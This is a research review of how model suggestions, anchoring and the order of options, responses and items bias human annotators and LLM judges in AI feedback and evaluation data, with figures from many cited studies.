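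The annotators applied some themes much more often when they saw suggestions. As a group, they applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with suggestions shown as text. A health department using the assisted labels would have concluded that people often based vaccination decisions on data, though unassisted annotators rarely saw that motive.

Suggestions also inflated the models' test scores. Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Each model's answers were the same in both tests, so neither model had improved.

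Simple agreement rates show how this happens. Suppose that a model agrees with independent annotators on a share a of items, and that assisted annotators adopt its suggestion without judging for themselves on a share c, whatever the item. Then

measured agreement = a + c(1 − a).

With a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, measured agreement is 0.8. For a better model with a = 0.9, it is 0.95, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 15 if annotators grade each model after seeing its own suggestions.

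A model gains an unfair advantage over others if it alone supplied the suggestions. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each of 360 sentences, one trained student wrote an analysis from scratch and another corrected it. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, without knowing its source.

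Both parsers scored about 82% against the analyses that a student had started. They scored 89% and 88% against corrected versions of their own output, which cut their apparent errors by about 36% on average. Each also gained two or three points when graded against corrections of the other's output, because the two parsers often gave the same answer. Students had to delete a mark beside each word to approve its analysis, so these gains did not come from skipped words. When a fifth student compared the versions without knowing their source, that student preferred the human-started one in 57% to 64% of the disagreements.

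Some studies find that suggestions save time. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interview transcripts. The experts worked through 96 words a minute without suggestions and 225 with them. With suggestions, they also chose more of the topics the model had assigned (71%, up from 44%), so some of the time saved may have come from checking less. Each expert labelled only one transcript with suggestions and one without, so the exact figures are unreliable.

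### Which wrong suggestions people miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes on a task with definite right answers. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

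They randomly divided participants into eight groups by combining three changes to the task:

- Participants who rejected a figure either had to type the correct one or only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants either could or could not win a bonus of 75 pence for being among the most accurate tenth.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, which had four wrong suggestions and three right ones. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which figures to count, even though the rules appeared on every screen. A safety annotator may similarly notice when a suggested label contradicts the plain meaning of a response, but miss a label that misapplies the developer's definition of harm.

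Having to type corrections discouraged participants from making them. Those who had to type accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). This difference, equal to one extra correct table for every seven people, disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for age, attitudes and other factors.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Suppose that compulsory typing raises undercorrection from 30% to 35% and lowers overcorrection from 20% to 15%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, as in this experiment, accuracy falls by 0.7 percentage points. If one in ten is wrong, accuracy rises by 4 points, because far more of the suggestions are right. But if the wrong suggestions are mostly dangerous responses that the model labeled safe, a developer may prefer to accept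 more false alarms.

Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. People's attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, and the more sceptical half were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more right ones. The task favoured rejecting suggestions, because four of the seven that were scored were wrong, and someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%. Sceptics might have no advantage with a more reliable model.

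Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much the suggestions anchored their answers compared with a blank form. Participants may have missed some errors because the tables were hard to read. On one table, the suggestion was correct, but seeing why required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants got the answer right.

### Why agreement can mean shared error

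When annotators all see the same suggested label, their agreement is a less reliable sign of quality because they have not reached their answers separately. Developers often treat agreement as a sign of quality on the assumption that people who reach the same answer separately are probably right.

In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (2025), Akter, Hunter and colleagues asked six analysts to assign topics to passages from school improvement plans. They measured agreement between analysts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Showing the analysts a model's suggestions raised kappa from 0.57 to 0.71. But their agreement with the model also rose, from 54.6% to 73.4%, so they may have been converging on the model's answers.

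In another condition, Akter and colleagues warned the analysts about anchoring and told them to treat the suggestions sceptically. Agreement with the model barely fell, to 71.4%, and kappa was 0.69. The analysts worked faster with the warning than without it, but practice may explain this because they did that condition last. Six analysts are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the warning clearly did not return them to their unassisted level.

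In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in agreement when the same people labelled social media comments about housing, first without suggestions and then with them. The mix of labels also changed significantly. The model's labels did not shift in the same way, which makes it less likely that the change came from differences between the comments in the two rounds.

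Some convergence is harmless or even useful. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025) describes a pilot, presented at a 2026 workshop, in which 18 people marked when events in surveillance-style videos began and ended and labelled them normal or abnormal. Each person worked on five videos with machine suggestions and five without. Suggestions cut the average time by 23% and raised agreement from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Annotators agreed more closely about when events began and ended, but the variety of labels they gave hardly changed.

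These annotators left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, so they did not simply approve what they saw. But they deleted no segments, so the model may still have influenced which parts of a video they treated as events. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot was too small to detect the loss of a minority interpretation.

Majority voting catches more of the errors that most people notice, but lets through more of the errors that most people miss. Suppose three people check each wrong suggestion, with independent chances of noticing the error. If each catches 82% of errors, the majority misses about 9%. If each catches only 31%, the majority misses 77%, compared with 69% for one person. Adding annotators would then make the wrong label look better supported.

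Other people's answers can also act as suggestions. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a search topic and compared their answers with expert labels. Showing workers how others had voted reduced accuracy from 80% to 76%, apparently because later workers followed early mistakes. In a larger test of 4,500 topic-document pairs, accuracy was 79% when workers could not see earlier votes and 69% when they could. Labelling teams run the same risk when they show someone a colleague's answer before asking for a second opinion.

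### When following a suggestion makes sense

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that following good advice is not a bias. His main example is a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and others, in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants the AI was 85% accurate, and it performed that well during practice but much worse in the main task. Collins argues that participants who trusted it were responding sensibly to what the researchers had told them.

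He also points out that measures that made people follow wrong advice less often made them follow right advice less often too, so overall accuracy hardly changed. In many other studies, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, and they lost accuracy by departing from its advice too often.

In a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, the AI rater that Jain and colleagues built judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, while people working alone judged 75.1% correctly. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have improved their accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. A developer who cares only about accurate labels has little reason to object to that, though using the model's labels directly would be cheaper than paying people to approve them.

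Showing annotators a model's label first can be a problem when the developer needs independent human evidence. Suppose a model and an annotator each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and both answers are equally common. When the two agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If the annotator copies the model, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. A developer who assumes the annotator judged independently will be too confident in the label.

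Human labels most need to be independent of the model's suggestions when they are used to test the model, because a model can't be properly tested against answers it supplied. Independence also matters for preference labels. Jain and colleagues note that people are, by definition, better than an AI at saying what people prefer, but if an annotator forms a preference while looking at a suggestion, the recorded answer may partly reflect the model's output.

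### LLM judges that see an earlier score

An LLM judge may also see a previous verdict before giving its own. For example, when a model rewrites a text until a judge accepts it, the software might include the last score in the judge's next prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how the earlier score affects the new one.

The researchers asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts included summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. One version of the prompt omitted the text's history. Another described the text as a revision, and a third added an attempt number and an earlier score. Each text stayed the same across versions, and the researchers drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

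Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when shown the invented score and attempt number. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate therefore fell by 22 percentage points. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may react differently.

The drops do not fully fit the anchoring formula, which predicts that a lower earlier score will pull the new one down further. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's scores fell by a similar amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. The judge may have been reacting partly to the number and partly to being told that an earlier version had failed. Kapetanovic and colleagues cannot separate these effects because the prompt with the score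 also contained the attempt number. They also did not test whether a high earlier score would raise the new one.

The researchers found the same problem in a task closer to safety labelling. A company's software had sorted messaging campaigns into compliant, drifting and prohibited, and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of 222 cases that the software had got wrong when it judged them from scratch, but only 11.3% when it saw the software's label. Of another 219 cases, which the software had got right, GPT-4.1 judged 167 correctly without seeing an earlier label. When the researchers gave it a wrong earlier label, it switched to that label in 17 of those 167.

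Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the history prevented the loss of accuracy on the campaign labels but did not reduce the drop in scores on the 0-to-5 scale. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. The safest option is to leave earlier scores out of the judge's prompt unless the judge needs them. This is easier with models than with people, since a developer can start a fresh conversation for every item.

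### Judging first, fewer suggestions and less persuasive ones

Annotators can judge an item before they see the suggestion, then decide whether to change their answer. If the form stores both answers, the developer gets an independent label and a revised one. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision reduced people's overreliance on AI advice. The drawback is that annotators have to judge every item in full, so the suggestion saves them no work.

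The first judgement needs to rest on the whole item. Eickhoff asked some workers to guess a document's relevance from its age, its length and a meaningless number, and then to reconsider after reading the text. Their final accuracy was 67%. Workers who saw everything at once reached 81%, and those who read the text first and saw the other details later did as well. A form meant to prevent anchoring could therefore cause it if it asks for a quick reaction to the opening lines of a response.

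Developers can also use suggestions, or people, for only some items. Jain and colleagues had 1,918 sentences to label. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the majority verdict of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Combining the two raised accuracy across all the sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. The developer should still record the 85% of labels accepted from the AI as the model's, since nobody checked them.

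Developers could also show a suggestion only when two different models agree, and leave the form blank for harder items. In the parsing experiment, Berzak and colleagues found that suggestions shared by both parsers led to analyses about as good as those a human had started. When only one parser had made a suggestion and a student approved it, a later judge preferred the human-started alternative between 74% and 85% of the time. But two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so developers could plant a few errors to check whether annotators still notice them.

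Developers can also keep the suggestion but make it less persuasive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of their fact-checking screen, one without assistance and nine with different kinds of help. Different people used each version, and the comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident:

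| What people saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotations | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No significant change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| The AI's verdict alone | Accuracy rose | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
| Verdict, quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | Accuracy rose most, to between 84% and 86% | Accuracy fell most |
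| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Hiding the AI's confidence may help when the screen shows only a verdict, but the evidence is limited. The verdict alone also lowered accuracy somewhat when the AI was wrong, though the drop was not statistically significant. If the screen includes the AI's reasoning, hiding its confidence does not prevent overreliance. Showing the quotations without the verdict or reasoning worked better. When Jain and colleagues gave people these quotations and let the AI decide the cases it was confident about, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

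In a later round, with people who had more practice at fact-checking, unassisted accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than no assistance.

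## The order of options, responses and items

Even a form with no preselected answer or suggested label has to present its answer options, the two responses being compared, and the items in a session in some order. Position in any of these sequences can change people's answers, which is called an order effect. The causes differ between the sequences, so a developer who randomises the order of the two responses may still get biased answers from the list of harm categories below them.

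### Answer options in a list

People who satisfice, or settle for the first acceptable answer, are more likely to choose options early in a list, which is known as a primacy effect. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) tested this prediction with the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults. Different groups of respondents saw a list of qualities that parents might value in a child in different orders. The study found a primacy effect, which was strongest among respondents classed as low in cognitive sophistication. The order also changed the correlations between answers, but the underlying pattern of values stayed much the same. A developer could therefore find a sensible structure in a set of harm labels and not notice that position had altered the count for each category.

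Shuffling a list of harm categories for each annotator spreads the advantage evenly, though it would not suit ranked diagnosis codes. A rating scale has a natural order, so developers can't shuffle it, but they can reverse it. Toepoel, Das and van Soest (2009), in *Design of Web Questionnaires*, did this with a Dutch web panel. About 900 people rated the quality of education on a five-point scale, and half of them saw the list upside down:

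| Answer | "Excellent" at the top | "Poor" at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent or very good | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| Good | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Fair or poor | 18.5% | 36.5% |

Few people chose the top option in either version, and most of the extra answers went to the option just below it. Answers to a question about quality of life shifted in the same direction, and reversing the scale had a larger effect on people aged 65 and over. In a separate experiment, Toepoel and colleagues arranged the five options in two rows and three columns, which also made the ratings more negative.

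Readers of most Western languages expect the leftmost or top option to be one end of the scale, and the rest to follow in a logical order. Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues (2021), in *Re-Examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First*, tracked the eye movements of 131 people and found that scales in a jumbled order took more effort to read. They also cite earlier eye-tracking studies in which people looked longer and more often at the beginning of a scale. A sensible design would therefore show the scale in one direction to half the annotators and in reverse to the rest. It would keep the direction fixed for each annotator, because someone used to one direction might click from habit after a switch.

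The order of score options can also affect LLM judges that rate one response at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a fixed order with scores averaged over several orders. Averaging clearly improved agreement with human scores only for strongly biased judges, and most of the improvement came from using about three random orders.

### Two responses on one screen

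Microsoft's search engine, Bing, uses many crowdworkers to compare pages of search results. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) showed 1,000 untrained workers two pages that were identical except that one had a neon green background, which made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% of workers preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right.

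Experienced workers showed a much smaller bias. Thomas and colleagues collected more than 50,000 preferences on about 5,000 pairs of pages, showing each pair five times in each left-right order. Being on the left increased a page's share of preferences by about 2%. The researchers note that this could still matter when a developer is testing a small change.

The Bradley-Terry formula can include such a bias as an extra term, b:

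P(left chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_L − r_R + b))).

Here r_L and r_R are the scores of the left and right responses. A positive b favours the left response and a negative b favours the right. If annotators choose the left one of two equally good responses 55% of the time, b is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. *DIAL* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver on such order effects in paired comparisons.

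Public rankings of chatbots often use Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. One unit in the Bradley-Terry formula equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points. A b of 0.20 therefore gives a model that always appears on the left an advantage of about 35 points.

Putting each model on a random side removes this advantage, but a developer who ignores the sides will still slightly underestimate the lead of the better response. Suppose its true lead is 1, which should give it a win rate of 73.1%. With b at 0.20, it wins about 77% of the time on the left and 69% on the right, for an average of 72.9%. The developer would therefore estimate a lead of 0.99.

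When responses are randomly assigned to sides, a judge's bias toward one side shrinks the measured gap between two nearly equal responses, and this effect grows quickly as the bias gets stronger. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that the gap shrinks to about 1 − D² times its size without the bias. D is the difference between how often the judge picks each side when the responses are equally good, so a 55–45 split gives a D of 0.10.

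| Left chosen when responses are equal | b | Elo gain from always being on the left | Share of a small gap that remains with random sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 7 | Over 99.9% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 | 99% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | 96% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 | 36% |

The formula treats position as a small bonus added to quality, so the bonus matters most in close comparisons. With b at 0.20, moving a response from right to left raises its win rate by 10 percentage points if the two responses are equal, but by only 0.7 points if its quality is already 4 higher. Careless clicking would shift the win rate just as much when one response is obviously better as when the two are close. It could also explain the neon green result, which Microsoft would have seen if 11% of workers always clicked the left page and the rest ignored position.

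### When random order is not random enough

Randomizing sides protects a comparison only if the side a response appears on is unrelated to anything else about the response. If a developer shuffles the prompts but always puts the current model on the left and the new version on the right, the shuffling doesn't help, because the new version is at the same disadvantage on every prompt. Swapping the sides on only some prompts reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If one model appears on the left 80% of the time and b is 0.20, it still gains about 21 Elo points over an equally good rival.

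Length causes a similar problem if the software puts the shorter response first to reduce scrolling. An analyst then could not tell a preference for the first response from a preference for shorter ones.

Even when each model's side of the screen is chosen at random, people can read the faster model's answer first if each response appears as soon as it is ready. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that users may also see faster responses as more fluent or reliable. Showing both responses only when the slower one is finished would hide the difference in speed.

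Some preference data have documented random placement. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when positions were random. This suggests little overall position bias, although a balanced total could hide groups of annotators with opposite biases.

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024), reports that annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Separate helpfulness ratings also favoured Response 2, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but order can affect ratings too, so they don't show which explanation is right. If position explained the whole difference in preferences, its effect would be about 23 Elo points.

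Public arenas are websites, such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models and vote. Researchers who use these votes can check whether the models were placed evenly by counting how often each appeared on each side. This requires the original positions, but many preference datasets keep only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Liu and colleagues point out that relabelling the winner as the first response erases the information needed to estimate position bias.

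### Position bias in LLM judges

LLM judges can be far more sensitive to position than the people in these studies. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 models of three sizes compare pairs of summaries, then compare them again in the opposite order. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%.

Recent models vary just as widely. *BayesJudge* (2026) used a similar test on summaries and counted how often each judge stuck to one position:

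| Judge | Chose the first summary both times | Chose the second both times | Estimated position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 |

If the position effect works like b, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the first of two equally good summaries only about 9% of the time.

Models used as judges often favour the second response, but many do not. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, all three models favoured it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time on data where people showed no bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot responses containing advertising. Most favoured the second version, but Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first, and GPT-5.4 was the only judge with no clear bias in either of the two test conditions. In *PerSo*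 (2026), 15 models chose between two persuaders. Twelve picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three preferred the second.

The same model can favour opposite positions. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in the table above, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The layout of the prompt may explain some of these reversals. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary when the article came last and overwhelmingly favoured the first when the article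 came first.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) offers a related explanation for order bias in AI preference labels. The labels agreed with human choices 63.0% of the time when the response people preferred came first, and 69.3% when it came second, closer to the instructions at the end of the prompt. Developers should therefore measure the bias again after reorganising a judge's prompt.

In the tests by Zarei and colleagues, judges that had to pick a winner chose the same position both times in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the larger model, so larger models are not always more consistent. The summaries were nearly equal in length and often similar in content, which probably made the choices unusually hard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias could almost disappear when one model was much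 better than the other, as the formula with b predicts.

### Swapping and averaging

Counterbalancing means showing each order equally often. With an LLM judge, a developer can do this for every single comparison:

1. The judge compares A and B, with A first.
2. In a new conversation, the judge compares them again with B first.
3. The software translates both verdicts from positions back into responses and averages them.

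If the judge chooses A in both orders, A wins. If it chooses the first position both times, each response gets one vote and the result is a tie. Unlike a single comparison in random order, this shows the developer which verdicts depended on position.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of model calls, and ties further raise the number needed for each usable label. A judge that sticks to one position in 24% of pairs needs about 2.6 calls for each clear winner, and one that does so in 53% needs about 4.3. Human annotators may remember their first answer, so a developer would do better to give each order to different people. For rankings, trying every order soon becomes impractical, since four responses have 24 possible orders and nine have 362,880. Rotating the list requires fewer orders. Four rotations of a four-response list put every response in every position once.

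Liu and colleagues studied methods that estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its choices respond to differences in quality, and give less weight to insensitive judges. A strong position bias makes a judge look less sensitive than it is, and averaging its choices over both orders does not correct this. With averaging, Llama-4-Scout's measured sensitivity was 54% of the value obtained by including a position term for each judge.

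Including that term changed which judges looked worst on three of four datasets and improved predictions on all four. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, it put GPT-4 in first place instead of Claude v1, matching the ranking from human votes. But the correction can't recover preferences from a model that chooses almost entirely by position. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response more than 99% of the time, and its estimated sensitivity in a held-out test was zero even after the correction.

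A developer can also let the judge declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues combined an "Equal" option with instructions to reflect on each criterion separately, which cut disagreement between the judge's verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%. They measured consistency rather than agreement with people, and a judge that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent. Wang and colleagues gave their human annotators no tie option, to discourage noncommittal answers. If position influences people in the same way, leaving out the option produces more decisive labels, but the order will determine some of the closest ones.

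### Items through a session

Annotators can judge later items against the ones they saw first. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024), people read product reviews one at a time and scored how positive each reviewer was, from 1 to 5. Those who started with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who started with very negative ones gave higher scores. The likely reason is contrast, since an ordinary review seems less positive after three very positive ones.

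Toker and colleagues then tried choosing the opening reviews to reduce this bias. Across 17 experiments with 1,640 annotators, they looked for openings that led to accurate scores and derived rules from them. The first review should not be extreme, the second should be very negative, and the third should be close to neutral. Annotators scored these three before the 15 that counted.

| Opening | Average error on the food reviews that followed |
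|---|---|
| No extra reviews | 0.58 |
| Three random reviews | 0.54 |
| Three chosen reviews | 0.47 |

These errors exclude about 0.19 points that are unavoidable when people give whole-number scores and the reference score is an average. When that amount is included, the chosen reviews cut the error by roughly 14%. The same rules worked for hotel reviews, reducing the error from 0.21 to 0.16. But if everyone gets the same opening, a badly chosen set would bias all the annotators in the same direction, while random openings at least vary from person to person.

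In Microsoft's data, by contrast, workers' later ratings tended to match their first. Thomas and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 ratings of web pages by almost 600 workers. If a worker's first rating in a session was "bad", later ratings were 9% more likely to be "bad". If the first was "perfect", later ones were 47% more likely to be "perfect". Differences in strictness between workers could produce this pattern without any anchoring, but then the match would last all session. Instead, it was strongest for the second rating and fell to chance level some time after the tenth.

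The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they disagree. Toker and colleagues controlled which reviews people saw first, while Thomas and colleagues looked at the first rating workers happened to give. Earlier experiments on search results also found effects in both directions, so a developer cannot assume that a harmful first response will make annotators stricter or more lenient with the next one.

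Scores can also drift as annotators tire. The Bing workers' ratings rose by about one point per hour on a 100-point scale, while their time on each page fell. Time of day had a larger effect. Average ratings ranged from 3.8 points below normal to 2.7 above, and were lowest late at night. If one model's responses are labelled on Monday morning and its successor's on Friday night, the difference in their scores partly reflects when they were labelled. Mixing both models' responses in the same sessions, in a different random order for each annotator, avoids this.

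### Several questions about one item

When a form asks several questions about the same response, the order of the questions can also affect the answers. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which the first answer became a reference point for the second. The poll asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Clinton's rating was 50% when pollsters asked about him first and 57% when they asked about Gore first. Gore's rating was 68% when they asked about him first and 60% when they asked about him second.

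Question order also affects LLM judges, but its effect on people is a poor predictor of its effect on models. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to label tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using the 3,000 tweets from the experiment by Kern and colleagues.

| Question order, compared with separate prompts | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
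|---|---|---|
| Both in one prompt, offensive language first | +2.7 points | +2.3 points |
| Both in one prompt, hate speech first | +1.1 points | −0.7 points |

Reversing the questions changed the share of tweets labelled as hate speech by 3 percentage points on average, but individual models differed widely. People reacted in the opposite way to the models when they saw both questions together, and the share of tweets they labelled as offensive fell by about 6 points. So testing a form on human annotators would not have predicted its effect on the models.

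Other choices mattered more than question order. Putting six tweets in one prompt lowered the offensive language rate by 5.9 points, and the hate speech rate ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. Running the same design again produced very similar labels, so a developer who only repeats a prompt will miss these effects.

Kang's July 2026 audit found a further difficulty in comparing models with people. In human surveys, question order changes the share of "yes" answers but barely changes the chance that a person's two answers differ (22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other in the Clinton and Gore poll). Kang tested whether this also held for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using the probabilities it assigned to each answer. For 17 of 18 question pairs, these probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Reversing the question order sometimes flipped an answer completely,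 and changing which label stood for "yes" altered several of the results.

A poll can detect a shift of seven percentage points because people's answers vary. A model that is almost certain of every answer may show no order effect on one question and a complete reversal on the next. Developers therefore need to test many items and swap the answer labels as well as the questions.

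## Placeholder text, examples and questions around the answer

In the Gallup poll on Clinton and Gore, answering one question changed how people answered the next. Sample answers, instructions and autocomplete can have similar effects, especially in comment and prompt boxes, where annotators write in their own words.

| Text | Example | Recorded if the annotator types nothing | What it can change |
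|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Grey "e.g. too long, too vague" that vanishes when typing starts | Nothing | The topic of a prompt, or the reasons in a comment |
| Prefilled text | "The response is accurate but" already in the box | The prefilled words | The wording of a critique, and whether it starts with praise |
| Worked example | A sample prompt or a rated response in the instructions | Nothing | Topic and phrasing, or where annotators draw the line between two ratings |
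| Autocomplete | Words that continue the annotator's sentence and that a key press accepts | Nothing | Wording, reasons and possibly the annotator's opinion |
| Earlier question | "Have you experienced this kind of prejudice?" above a harm scale | Nothing | The rating itself |

Prefilled text works like a default answer. If annotators submit it unchanged, the dataset will contain a critique they didn't write. Placeholder text, examples and questions can only influence what annotators write or choose.

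Most of the experiments come from surveys and essay writing. Three studies are closer to AI feedback: PRISM's ratings of chatbot responses, an experiment on preferences between paths in a simple game, and a study of hate speech labels.

### Placeholders and examples in surveys

Survey companies mostly recommend using placeholders to show what kind of answer is expected. Snap Surveys' *Using placeholder text* calls them "ghost text", and Alchemer's *Add Placeholder Text to Textbox and Essay Questions* suggests them for phone numbers and postcodes. A placeholder that shows a date format is unlikely to bias answers, but one that contains a sample opinion might.

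Few studies have tested placeholders directly. In *Using Placeholder Text in Narrative Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, Kunz, Quoß and Gummer (2021) ran an experiment in Germany that tested lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, as a way to get fuller answers from people who don't want to make the effort. Because lorem ipsum has no topic, the experiment cannot show whether a sample opinion would steer what people write.

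Researchers have learned more about examples printed with the question. *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions* describes experiments in which respondents reported eating more when the examples were common foods than when they were rare ones. Examples that were unusual for their food category had a larger effect than typical ones, probably because people think of the typical ones anyway.

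Examples can also make people recall less. *Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires* reports a field experiment with 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The researchers predicted that examples would help people remember events that do not easily come to mind, but that examples of events people would have remembered anyway might reduce recall. The results generally matched these predictions.

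If the same holds for feedback forms, mentioning an obvious fault in the comment box, such as rudeness, will add little and may crowd out other complaints. Mentioning a fault that annotators tend to miss, such as an invented citation, should help them find it, but it will also raise the number of reports of invented citations relative to faults the form does not mention.

### Instruction examples that reappear in the data

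Developers often train and test language models on questions that crowdworkers write after reading a few samples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared the samples with the finished questions in 14 datasets. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's samples appeared in 73% of those samples and about 60% of the workers' questions. In Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a text refers to, 36% of the samples and about 59% of the workers' questions asked for a name.

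These figures overstate the influence of the samples, because some patterns are common in any set of questions. In several datasets, the pattern was just "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did". In one of them, MultiRC, this pattern appeared in 14% of the samples but about 40% of the questions, so workers are unlikely to have copied it from the samples in most cases.

Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples:

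| Task | Pattern | With samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| Who or what a text refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

Samples also reduced the number of different patterns from 10 to 4 in the first task and from 9 to 5 in the second. These differences are large, but their exact sizes are uncertain because only ten people took part. Even without samples, more than a third of the questions about duration began with "how long", which is the natural way to ask.

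Adding more examples may not solve the problem. In five datasets with relatively many examples, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool. For a developer who pays people to write harmful requests to test a chatbot, this would reduce the risk that most of the requests are variations on the two examples in the instructions.

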